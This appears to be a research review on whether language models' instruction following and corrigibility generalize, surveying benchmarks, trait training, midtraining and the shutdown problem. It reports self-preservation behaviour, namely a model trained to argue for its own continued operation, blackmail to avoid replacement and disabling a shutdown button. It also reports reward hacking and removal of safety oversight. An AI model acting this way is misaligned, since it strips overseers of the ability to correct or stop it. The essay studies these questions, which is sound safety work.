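Zeng's experiment used two conflicting instructions. Conflicts like this are useful because when a model would have done what an instruction asks anyway, its compliance is only weak evidence that it is inclined to follow instructions. Nearly any chatbot will answer politely and in correct English, for example, whether or not the user asks it to. A model that ignored every instruction could still do well on a test full of such requests.

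One way to isolate the effect of an instruction is to compare how often the model does something with and without it:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{asked}} - p_{\text{unasked}}}{1 - p_{\text{unasked}}}.$$

Suppose a coding model writes tests for 80% of its programs unasked and for 90% when asked. The instruction removed half of the omissions, so its effect is 0.5. If the model never wrote tests unasked, reaching 90% when asked would be an effect of 0.9. Researchers can therefore learn more from instructions that conflict with the model's defaults, earlier examples or another instruction.

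### Rules that oppose a model's defaults

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models 60 programming jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules about matters such as workflow, code style and what to report. To find out what models do by default, they withheld rules and ran the jobs on nine models. They labeled a rule as going against defaults if at least five of the nine tended to do the opposite. Where they lacked this evidence, they mostly relied on earlier labels.

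The 12 models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed defaults. Every model scored lower on these rules than it did overall, by an average of 5.8 points. The overall score includes these rules, which account for about 52% of its verdicts, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is larger, at about 12 points.

Even so, the models followed rules against defaults about 72% of the time, far more often than we would expect from coincidence. The 12-point gap also doesn't reflect inclination alone, since a model may have had little practice at things it rarely does unasked. The labels describe what most of the nine models did, so a particular model may have had a different default.

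The scoring adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.2 helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues tried a different judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed only 62% of the time. But when programs did all the checking, the gap was still positive for every model and averaged 13 points, so the judge can't have created it.

The models broke rules that required an action or set a minimum 23.8% of the time, and rules that forbade an action or set a maximum 20.8% of the time. We would expect this similarity if instruction following were a general disposition. Success varied more with the subject of the rule, from 70.9% on rules about output to 82.6% on numerical limits.

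### Fifty turns of contrary examples

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested whether examples can override an instruction. The user's first message gives the model an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA", and asks a factual question. Then come 1 to 50 prepared turns in which the assistant always answers "EU" and the user just asks another question. The model then answers a new question itself. They tested each instruction at 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each length.

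Five of the instructions called for a fixed phrase. Eight others called for a full response, such as translating each question into Russian when the prepared answers were in French. The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths:

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
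| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

With fixed phrases, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Hermes-4 and Qwen3 235B followed the instruction at most 50% of the time after a single contrary turn, while Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after 50 contrary turns. Writing "USA" takes almost no skill, so a lack of ability in the usual sense can't explain these failures.

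Eleven of the 13 models did better with full responses, and the two Llama models did worse. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller tested three models on two more kinds of instruction. The first was to classify each question with a single word, which requires reading the question. The results resembled those for fixed phrases. The second was to write a few sentences on a set topic, whatever the question was, and the models resisted the examples at least as well as with the original full responses. This suggests that the variety of the text helped, rather than the need to think about the question.

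This fits the elicitation view, which predicts that strong habits of text prediction will override instructions. An identical phrase repeated 50 times is about the easiest pattern for a language model to continue. French translations of different questions share a language but few words, so the model has less to copy.

### What reasoning changes

Letting the models reason before answering helped a great deal. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% with fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% with full responses. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% with full responses. With fixed phrases it rose to 64% from either 10% or 17%, as the paper gives different starting rates in different places.

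The reasoning also shows that different failures can produce the same wrong answer. In one conversation, Hermes-4 concluded that the instruction to use Russian must have been a mistake and that the user had probably meant French, since the earlier answers were all in French. This reading is questionable, but the model was still considering what the user wanted. In another, the model reasoned that it should answer "USA" and then answered "EU". It had apparently decided to follow the instruction, but the pattern still determined the output.

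Training on checkable constraints (RLVR) did not make OLMo 3.1 32B more resistant. Camassa and Shiller compared the model after three stages of training. With full responses, it followed the instruction 4% of the time after training on demonstrations, 22% after training on preferences, and 22% after the final stage, RLVR. With fixed phrases, the rates were 4%, 11% and 11%. RLVR often improves scores on tests such as IFEval, so the lack of any gain here is further evidence that it teaches a fairly narrow kind of compliance.

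Asking the models what they would do was an unreliable substitute for testing them. Just before the final question, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time, but it did so 93% of the time. Making a prediction also changed some models' behavior, lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of following the instruction from 41% to 14% and raising GPT-5.2's from 10% to 33%.

### When content outweighs the instruction

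Some of the fixed phrases matched a model's trained values or knowledge, such as "I love being helpful" and "The earth is round", and others contradicted them, such as "I hate being helpful" and "The earth is flat". Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to give matching phrases 87% of the time and contradictory ones 6% of the time, a gap of 81 points. The next largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the average gap was 12 points.

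The content of the phrase seems to have decided Opus 4.6's answers, with the instruction making little difference. When the instruction asked for "I love being helpful", the prepared answers said "I hate being helpful", and vice versa. The model gave the agreeable or true phrase 87% of the time when the instruction asked for it. It gave that phrase about 94% of the time when only the prepared answers contained it, assuming that nearly all the answers that didn't follow the instruction repeated the prepared phrase. These results therefore don't show that the model follows instructions firmly when it agrees with them.

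When the instruction was to work a liking or a dislike of being helpful into each full response, the gap for Opus 4.6 nearly disappeared, falling to 1 point. For GPT-5.2, it grew from 22 points to 48. Kimi K2 instead followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking. These comparisons rest on a single pair of instructions, so the exact figures may not mean much. Still, a disposition to follow instructions whatever their content should have produced small gaps in both settings, and for most of these models at least one gap was well above 5 points.

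### Departing from the usual goal of a task

Habits from training can compete with an instruction even without contrary examples in the prompt. Besides asking for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina told Qwen3.5 models to report the opposite of a text's sentiment or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They again counted failures only on items the model had answered correctly under the normal instruction.

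The sentiment results resembled those for reading questions. When told to give the opposite sentiment, the smallest model still gave the true one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the largest did so 2% to 9% of the time. The arithmetic results were different. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the correct option on 98% of the reading questions where it should have chosen a wrong one, but it gave the original answer on only 22% to 24% of the arithmetic problems where it should have doubled it. This may exaggerate the difference, because any other number counted as compliance, including a failed attempt at doubling.

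Larger models sometimes failed more often. On one arithmetic dataset, the 27-billion-parameter model failed 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Wording also made a large difference to models of intermediate size. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% over three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the rates for the best and worst wordings must have differed by more than 80 points. Recent models mostly handle rewording well, but this one did not when the instruction conflicted with the task's usual goal.

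The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and, for multiple-choice and sentiment questions, looked only at the first token of the answer. Under one wording of the instruction, the model had to work out the correct option and then choose a different one without writing anything down. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the difficulty of doing both steps at once.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, tested larger models, many of which could reason first. They looked for conventions in the data that developers use for instruction tuning, such as correct answers and well-commented code, and wrote instructions that reverse them. The benchmark has 1,012 prompts of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Other language models judge the responses, and the judges agreed with human experts 98% of the time after adjustments. The table gives some of the English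 scores:

| Model | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Correcting a faulty question |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus (reasoning) | 80.1 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | 32.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 85.4 | 21.9 | 34.8 |

All four models could leave out comments when asked, and did so at similar rates. But their willingness to give wrong answers differed by up to 68 points, and the model that did best at this did worst with faulty questions. The last column partly tests whether models notice mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about inclination, but a wrong answer is easy to produce. A single disposition to comply should not lead Qwen3-235B-Instruct to follow one of these unusual requests 85% of the time and another 22%. Separate skills or habits explain this better, though training in honesty may also have taught some models to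 resist requests for false answers in particular.

The language of the request also mattered, even though the English and Chinese prompts are translations of each other. When asked for deliberately wrong answers, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.4 in English and 94.6 in Chinese, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.6 in English and 13.6 in Chinese. So even if a general tendency to follow instructions carries over between languages, as InstructGPT's French story suggested, it can carry over unevenly when the instruction conflicts with a habit.

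Reasoning seemed to help here too. The version of Qwen3-235B without it scored only 21.9 and 20.4 in the two languages when asked for deliberately wrong answers. *Inverse IFEval* suggests that reasoning lets a model interpret an unusual request and check a draft against it. If so, some of the failures without reasoning happen because the model doesn't recognize what is being asked or can't carry it out. But the two versions had different training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

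### When two instructions conflict

Developers usually want the system prompt to take priority when a user's request conflicts with it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether six leading models follow this rule, using simple conflicts such as incompatible formatting requirements. Placing an instruction in the system prompt did not reliably give it priority. The models tended to favor certain constraints over their opposites, regardless of which was supposed to take priority. Claims of authority, expertise or majority support influenced them more than whether an instruction came from the system prompt or the user.

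The model obeys one of the instructions either way, as in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment, so ignoring the order of priority doesn't show that it isn't inclined to comply. But its preference for certain constraints is again evidence against a single tendency to comply that is equally strong for all of them.

Huang and colleagues ran a related experiment with nine older models. They wrote four pairs of conflicting rules and swapped the places where the rules appeared, so that a preference for one rule would not be mistaken for a preference for one place. Rules in system prompts, project files and user messages tied for the highest priority, and usually prevailed over rules in descriptions of tools and reusable skills. The models gave some sources more weight than others, but on average they did not put the developer above the user. Only six of the nine models individually followed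 the overall order.

### Do the same models do well everywhere?

Even if compliance depends on the kind of instruction, some models could be more inclined to comply than others across the board. A model that ranked high on one test would then rank high on the rest. Camassa and Shiller report that the ranking of their models was broadly the same for fixed phrases and full responses. They don't give a correlation, but one can calculate it from their results, along with rough equivalents for two of the other studies. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship:

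| Rankings compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules against defaults, and the other coding rules | 12 | about 0.9 |
| Contrary examples with fixed phrases, and with full responses | 13 | about 0.8 |
| IFEval and Inverse IFEval | 13 | about 0.5 |

The correlations are higher when the two tests are more alike. The first compares rules from the same programming jobs, so skill as a coding agent could explain much of the correlation. The second compares two versions of one experiment. A model that is easily swayed by earlier turns would do badly on both, but it might still follow a word limit. The third compares instructions that differ more, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked 5th on IFEval but 13th on Inverse IFEval in the paper's chart, or 15th according to its text.

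Two other comparisons also count against a strong general tendency. Camassa and Shiller found no significant correlation between how well models resisted contrary examples with fixed phrases and how they scored on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints. With full responses, the correlation was 0.55, just short of significance. Claude Opus 4.7 led Huang and colleagues' test on code, but GPT-5.5 came first when they tried their method on 40 cases outside programming. These samples are small, but if models differed in a strong general tendency to follow instructions, their ranking should have been more stable.

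Factor analysis can test this on a larger scale. It looks for a small number of hidden skills that explain why models that do well on one task also do well on certain others. In *IQ Test for LLMs*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied it to 60 models and 44 tasks. Leaving aside the scaling of scores, they assume that the score of model $i$ on task $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c} \theta_{ic}\,\lambda_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

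where $\theta_{ic}$ is how much of skill $c$ the model has, $\lambda_{jc}$ (the loading) is how strongly the task depends on that skill, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the skills don't explain. They found eight factors and called one of them "instruction following".

The benchmarks barely support that label. The analysis finds only patterns in the scores. Language models then suggested a name for each factor based on the tasks with the highest loadings, and the researchers reviewed the names. The highest loading for the instruction-following factor in the table of results is 0.33, which means the factor explains about 11% of the variation in that task's scores (the square of the loading). The highest loading for the entailment factor is 0.92, or about 85%.

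Maimon and colleagues discuss the factor in connection with one task, TruthfulQA-Generation, and describe its main challenge as avoiding made-up answers. A model could do well on it by being accurate or cautious without being especially good at following instructions. Their longer name for the factor, "Truthful Instruction Generation", reflects the task's focus on truthfulness, but a weak link to a test of truthfulness is little reason to include "Instruction" in the name.

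Even a better-supported factor would not have shown that instruction following is separate from other skills. The paper's method assumes that the eight skills are uncorrelated, so it could not have found that models which follow instructions well also tend to reason well. Factor analysis also detects only differences between models, so, like the probes described earlier, it would miss an inclination that was always present. Such an inclination is a real possibility here, since most of the tasks the paper describes, such as answering a question or summarizing an article, are routine for instruction-tuned models.

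## Does training a model to accept correction carry over?

Developers can train a model directly to accept correction instead of relying on instruction following to make it corrigible. But their examples can't cover every situation in which someone might need to stop or retrain the model, so the training has to carry over to new ones. The experiments closest to this question trained corrigibility together with other traits, or trained different behavior, so they provide only indirect evidence.

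### What reward models learn to prefer

A model trained with a reward model will learn to accept correction only if the reward model prefers responses that do so. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested whether reward models learn to judge instruction following in general. They replaced the last layer of Meta's LLaMA-30B with one that gives each response a score $s$, then trained it to compare two responses, A and B, to the same instruction:

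$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B),$$

where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability.

The researchers trained models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, using 69 such shifts in eight categories. Six categories involve a large change, for instance in subject, difficulty or language. The other two test for specific mistakes, such as preferring a human-like response that breaks the instruction, or preferring short responses because the good ones in training were short.

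Large changes often caused little trouble. A reward model trained only on Python code judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy, or 90% according to the paper's appendix. But reward models with equally narrow training did badly on the tests for specific mistakes, so this accuracy may not reflect a general grasp of instruction following. One of these tests uses prompts that offer rewards for disobedience. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name, without capital letters, an animal that barks, but the prompt adds that a response in capitals would earn $100.

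| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Code | Requests for wrong answers | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Math | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows that LLaMA-30B learned to make these judgments from at most 650 examples, so the failures probably don't come from a lack of ability, although direct training may also have taught it some new skills. The test about survival and influence seems the closest to corrigibility. Based on the published figures, accuracy on that test was at most about 64% after training on general instructions.

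Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models tended to favor whichever response the original LLaMA-30B considered more probable. Across the 69 shifts, they agreed with this rule on 70% of examples but chose the right response on only 66%. The rule's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how much the reward models' test mistakes overlapped with the rule's ($r = 0.2$), which suggests they didn't simply learn it as a shortcut during training. The researchers suggest, on what they consider weak evidence, that reward models instead pick up on features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona.

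Larger models did better after large changes of subject or format, but not on the tests for specific mistakes. LLaMA-30B was the largest model tested and is far weaker than current models, so these accuracies may not apply to today's reward models. Even so, success on a new subject doesn't show that a model has learned to judge obedience. In most subjects the obedient response is also the one that web text makes likely, but that may not be true when the request is to accept shutdown.

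For most of the shifts examined, replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the target kind completely changed how the reward model generalized. But when all the good responses in training were short, the model kept preferring short responses even after 10% of the examples contradicted this preference.

### Corrigibility as one of fifteen traits

In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train good behavior more broadly. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they used a language model to write realistic conversations about fifteen "beneficial traits" in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a user wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visitor arrives in 50 minutes. Changing the lights would require new firmware.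 A good response updates only a few idle robots, if any, and plans how to undo the change.

Corrigibility was one of the traits. The paper's definition includes accepting correction and shutdown, staying open to redirection, finding out what people want, and keeping human oversight in place. A corrigible model also doesn't manipulate people or protect its own goals from change.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of reinforcement learning. The baseline used standard training data, and the second model used these conversations for 5% of its data. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, which covered matters such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.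 The model also improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used real user data, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points, so the gains can't come only from the model recognizing artificial tests.

To test whether the effect carried over to other domains, the team trained another model in which the 5% portion contained only health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. On programming problems with no honest solution, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A patchwork of skills tied to medical questions would not produce these gains.

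The researchers also scored seven of the traits directly, on conversations left out of training:

| Trait | Baseline | After trait training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.264 | 0.468 | 0.204 |
| Showing assumptions and uncertainty | 0.323 | 0.467 | 0.144 |
| Truthfulness | 0.371 | 0.542 | 0.171 |
| Planning for what could go wrong | 0.372 | 0.576 | 0.204 |
| Protecting the less powerful party | 0.499 | 0.724 | 0.225 |
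| Resisting rule by status or dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 | 0.237 |
| Applying the same standards to everyone | 0.532 | 0.764 | 0.232 |

Corrigibility had the lowest score before training, improved by about the average amount, and still had nearly the lowest score afterwards. Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested released models up to GPT-5.5 and list corrigibility among those models' remaining relative weaknesses. Refusals rose from 5.9% to 10.0% on the corrigibility conversations, but they don't explain the gain, which was almost the same when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

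These results are good evidence that training on a set of traits can improve behavior in new domains and on new kinds of test, but much weaker evidence about corrigibility. The model was trained on corrigibility, and the test conversations came from the same generator as the training conversations, so the rise from 0.264 to 0.468 shows that the model learned what it was trained to do. The score also combines several behaviors, so a model could raise it by asking users more often what they want, without becoming more willing to accept shutdown.

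The health-only run doesn't fill this gap, because the paper reports no corrigibility score for it. The team also didn't train corrigibility alone, or train the other fourteen traits without it. Training only the other fourteen would show whether a model that becomes more honest and careful also becomes more willing to accept correction. Training corrigibility alone in a few domains would show whether it carries over to the other domains.

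A control experiment used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. The resulting model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while trait training improved results on seven. Trait training had no significant effect on an instruction-following benchmark (0.164 before and 0.176 after). Instruction following therefore seems at least partly separate from these other good behaviors. Corrigibility was not among the ten evaluations, so we can't tell whether rewarding instruction following would have improved it.

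Trait training may also have made the model harder to change. When the researchers fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before the reinforcement learning. This resistance helps against people who want to corrupt a model, but developers also need to be able to correct it. Prompts that asked for careful medical advice worked as well on the trait-trained model as on the baseline, so its resistance to prompts was selective. The paper doesn't similarly test whether the model resists helpful retraining. The comparison also doesn't show that the traits caused the resistance to fine-tuning, since ordinary reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

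### One trait or many?

Before the training experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for a common factor behind good behavior. They ranked 13 OpenAI models on each of 33 alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation across all pairs of evaluations was 0.107, so a model's rank on one evaluation is usually a poor guide to its rank on another.

The average was still higher than chance would explain. When the researchers shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times, the average nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The first principal component, the weighted combination of evaluations that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, captured 28.2% of that variation. If one trait determined every score, the figure would be close to 100%. With 33 unrelated evaluations and a great many models, it would be about 3%, but with only 13 models, it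 was 15% to 21% for the shuffled scores.

So the models seem to differ in some shared tendency, but it doesn't account for most of the variation. Greater ability doesn't fully explain this tendency. After the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component still captured 28.8% of the variation. However, all 13 models came from one company, which may have worked on many of these problems at once. Newer models would then do better on many evaluations even if each improvement had its own cause.

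Some of the details look more like a patchwork. Two evaluations of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, correlated strongly, but two evaluations of reward hacking did not. If reward hacking isn't one trait across tests, it is risky to assume that corrigibility is. The analysis can't show whether it is, because it included corrigibility only as part of a combined score for the beneficial traits. Like the factor analysis of instruction following, it would also miss a disposition that all the models share equally.

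The training experiment is better evidence for a shared disposition, because changing 5% of the data changed many kinds of behavior. But one intervention can affect many separate habits. For example, rewarding honest answers might reduce both deception and cheating on code even if the two don't depend on a single internal trait.

### Compliance as part of a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation for this kind of broad transfer. A base model learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it learns to simulate them. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, because training makes the Assistant more like that character.

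On this account, a character who is honest about medical evidence is probably also honest about whether a program works, so training on health conversations should reduce cheating on code. It also fits the reward models that favored an agreeable persona over obedience. Compliance would be one of the Assistant's traits and would depend on the others. That could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to state things it agreed with far more often than instructions to state the opposite.

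The best support comes from experiments that change the training requests but keep the responses the same. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests often become malicious in unrelated conversations, but this mostly doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A character who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, while one who does so on request is only following instructions. If models learned only to write insecure code when given programming tasks, the wording of the request should matter much less.

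The account gives less reason for optimism about corrigibility. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being turned off or modified among the traits that rarely appear in fiction. Making the Assistant more like a kind, competent person might not make it accept shutdown, since most such people would not. Good values could even make it less corrigible. Because Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, they predict that it would also not want its developers to retrain it to comply with them. They therefore recommend adding examples of AI characters with the desired traits to the training text.

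Almost any result can be explained afterwards by imagining a suitable character, so the account is most useful when it is used to predict results. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They think much heavier training after pretraining could produce goals that don't belong to any character, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025.

The same examples can also teach a narrow habit or a general rule, depending on what accompanies them. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math answers that put the final result in a box. The model boxed only 10.3% of its answers on other subjects. That rate rose to 94.5% when each training response also stated, in the first person, that the model always boxes its final answer. An irrelevant sentence about the question belonging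 to a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%. The persona account would explain the first increase, since a character who always boxes answers would do so on any subject, but neither it nor the researchers can easily explain the second.

They also trained a model on single question-and-answer pairs to argue for its own continued operation. It then did so in 36 longer scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, most strongly when the training answers gave explicit personal reasons. So an attitude toward shutdown can carry over to new situations, at least similar ones. But this experiment trained the opposite of corrigibility, and acceptance of correction may not carry over in the same way.

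### Describing good behavior in advance

If the Assistant's character draws on pretraining text, developers could add documents about well-behaved AI systems. Alignment midtraining does this after ordinary pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action, and a second copy on the same number of documents in which AI systems choose the misaligned action. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

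On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on aligned documents scoring best. The difference mostly disappeared on less similar tests. In chat evaluations, the copies trained on either kind of document usually scored about the same as each other, and at least as high as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that both kinds of document made alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved.

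The two chat evaluations related to corrigibility gave different results. The copy trained on aligned documents did better when it could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but it did no better than the copy trained on misaligned documents when it could remove safety oversight. OpenAI used only one type of document and about 340 million tokens, so other kinds of midtraining may work better. Anthropic reports a more positive result for midtraining on a written specification of how a model should behave. This midtraining followed by fine-tuning on aligned responses reduced misaligned actions more than the fine-tuning alone, at every amount of fine-tuning data tested from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

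Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested more directly whether a model will follow a rule it has only read about. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the models needed only five of them in the fine-tuning examples. The models learned those five almost perfectly. For the other two, midtraining on the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

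Even these gains depended partly on examples. The documents included cases of AI dispatchers following the two clauses, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced those cases with general descriptions. In a second setting, an invented programming language, the longer models were fine-tuned, the less often they used the rules that fine-tuning left out. If corrigibility behaves like these rules, developers can't rely on a written commitment to accept shutdown unless they also train the model on examples of doing so.

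Contrary examples had a much larger effect. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. The model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13%. De la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless fine-tuning on unrelated material could also erase trained alignment behavior.

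The change didn't show up in conversation. The model now mostly chose the cheaper crew, but it could still recall the charter's clauses, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as before. A model might likewise describe itself as accepting correction long after its training has stopped making it accept correction.

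## What each answer implies for corrigibility

The experiments on correction are too indirect to show whether language models have a general tendency to accept it or only a collection of separate skills. But we can still work out what would follow from each possibility.

### The shutdown problem

The term "corrigibility" comes from a paper about a different kind of system, one that pursues a goal as effectively as it can. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system by four behaviors. It tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other AI systems.

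Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and keeps that goal, so by default it has a reason to resist both shutdown and retraining. Soares and colleagues studied a simple case with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. An obvious design scores the agent on its ordinary task ($U_N$) unless someone presses the button, and on shutting down ($U_S$) if someone does:

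$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody does.} \end{cases}$$

It is difficult to decide how many points an agent should get for shutting down. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button loses the agent 1 point. If shutting down earns 2 points, the agent averages 6 points by leaving the button alone and gets 9 by disabling it, so it disables it. If shutting down earns 20 points, the agent averages 15 by leaving the button alone, but it can get 20 by pressing the button itself or alarming the programmers into pressing it.

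Giving the agent exactly 10 points removes both incentives, but it also makes the agent indifferent to the button, so the agent has no reason to repair it. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. They also rejected penalties for deception, because a capable agent would look for ways to mislead people that the penalty didn't cover.

### The basin of attraction

A model that does what people want might avoid this problem. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued for something similar in a 2017 post, also titled *Corrigibility*, about agents that act on their overseer's short-term preferences. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the button because that is what the overseer wants, so nobody has to balance its incentives. It also doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that people dislike being lied to.

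Christiano's main claim is that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction". An agent that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants can still predict that the overseer would like the mistake fixed, so it helps fix the mistake and tries to build successors with fewer mistakes. Many imperfect starting points would therefore lead toward an acceptable result, and developers would only need to start close enough to corrigibility.

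How well a model can help correct its own mistakes depends on where the mistake is. A model that is wrong about how its overseer likes reports formatted can still help correct that, but a model with a faulty tendency to accept correction may not, because the process relies on that tendency. If models have a general disposition to follow instructions, one that follows other requests will probably also follow "tell us about your flaws and let us fix them". If instruction following is a patchwork of learned tasks, training may have missed this one, and a model that reports flaws in its code might not report flaws in its goals. Christiano conceded that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to failures of reliability.

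Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that this process will stop working too early. He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they see, but they can't learn how the ship would handle a storm after ten years at sea. Developers likewise test an AI system while it has little power and has learned little on its own. Once they have fixed the visible flaws, they have no evidence to guide further fixes, and training against bad behavior may hide a flaw without removing it. The system can't help much either, because it also has to guess how it will change.

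One commenter asked whether a system might notice a problem as it arises and report it while it is still willing to. Gillen agreed this was possible for gradual changes, but most of the examples he could think of were more sudden. The basin argument therefore gives developers some reason to expect help with flaws they or the system can already see, but less reason to expect the remaining flaws to be harmless.

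### Twenty kinds of correction

Even if two groups of models accept correction equally often on average, the risks can be very different. Suppose developers train many models and consider 20 kinds of correction, such as stopping a task, giving up a password, accepting retraining and shutting down. For each kind, 95% of the models accept it. The table shows what happens under three assumptions about how the failures are related:

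| How failures are related | Models that accept all 20 kinds | Models that refuse all 20 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (patchwork) | $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ | about 1 in $10^{26}$ |
| Shared within four groups of five kinds | $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ | 1 in 160,000 |
| One disposition governs all | 95% | 5% |

If a single refusal could be disastrous, a single disposition is much safer, because 95% of models with one accept every kind of correction, compared with 36% of patchwork models. But the patchwork is safer if developers can fall back on another kind of correction. A patchwork model that refuses to shut down will probably still let them revoke its passwords. If failures are independent, only 1 patchwork model in 8,000 refuses three particular kinds of correction, compared with 1 in 20 models with a single disposition.

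The two cases also require different tests. Suppose a model accepts the first ten kinds. If one disposition governs all twenty, the model will accept the other ten too, and testing one kind would have been enough. If failures are independent, the chance that it accepts the other ten is only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$, so developers need to test every kind they care about.

If instruction following is a single disposition, varying the circumstances of the test is more useful. Developers could change who asks, how much of the model's work would be lost, and whether the model seems to be under observation. If one of these factors turns the disposition off, every kind of correction fails at once, and no number of tests under normal conditions would reveal this failure.

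### Why general obedience isn't enough

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd argues for relying on instruction following in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He argues that developers would not have to specify human values precisely and could tell the system to stop, to be honest and to check with them before doing anything important. They could also ask how it would interpret various commands, then retrain it if they disliked the answers. Herd expects this collaboration to create a broad basin of its own.

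In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd still preferred instruction following to giving AI human values, but he now expected it to be harder. One problem is that current training rewards a model for carrying out the last instruction it received. A model whose main goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, so a strong drive to carry out one instruction could make it resist the next.

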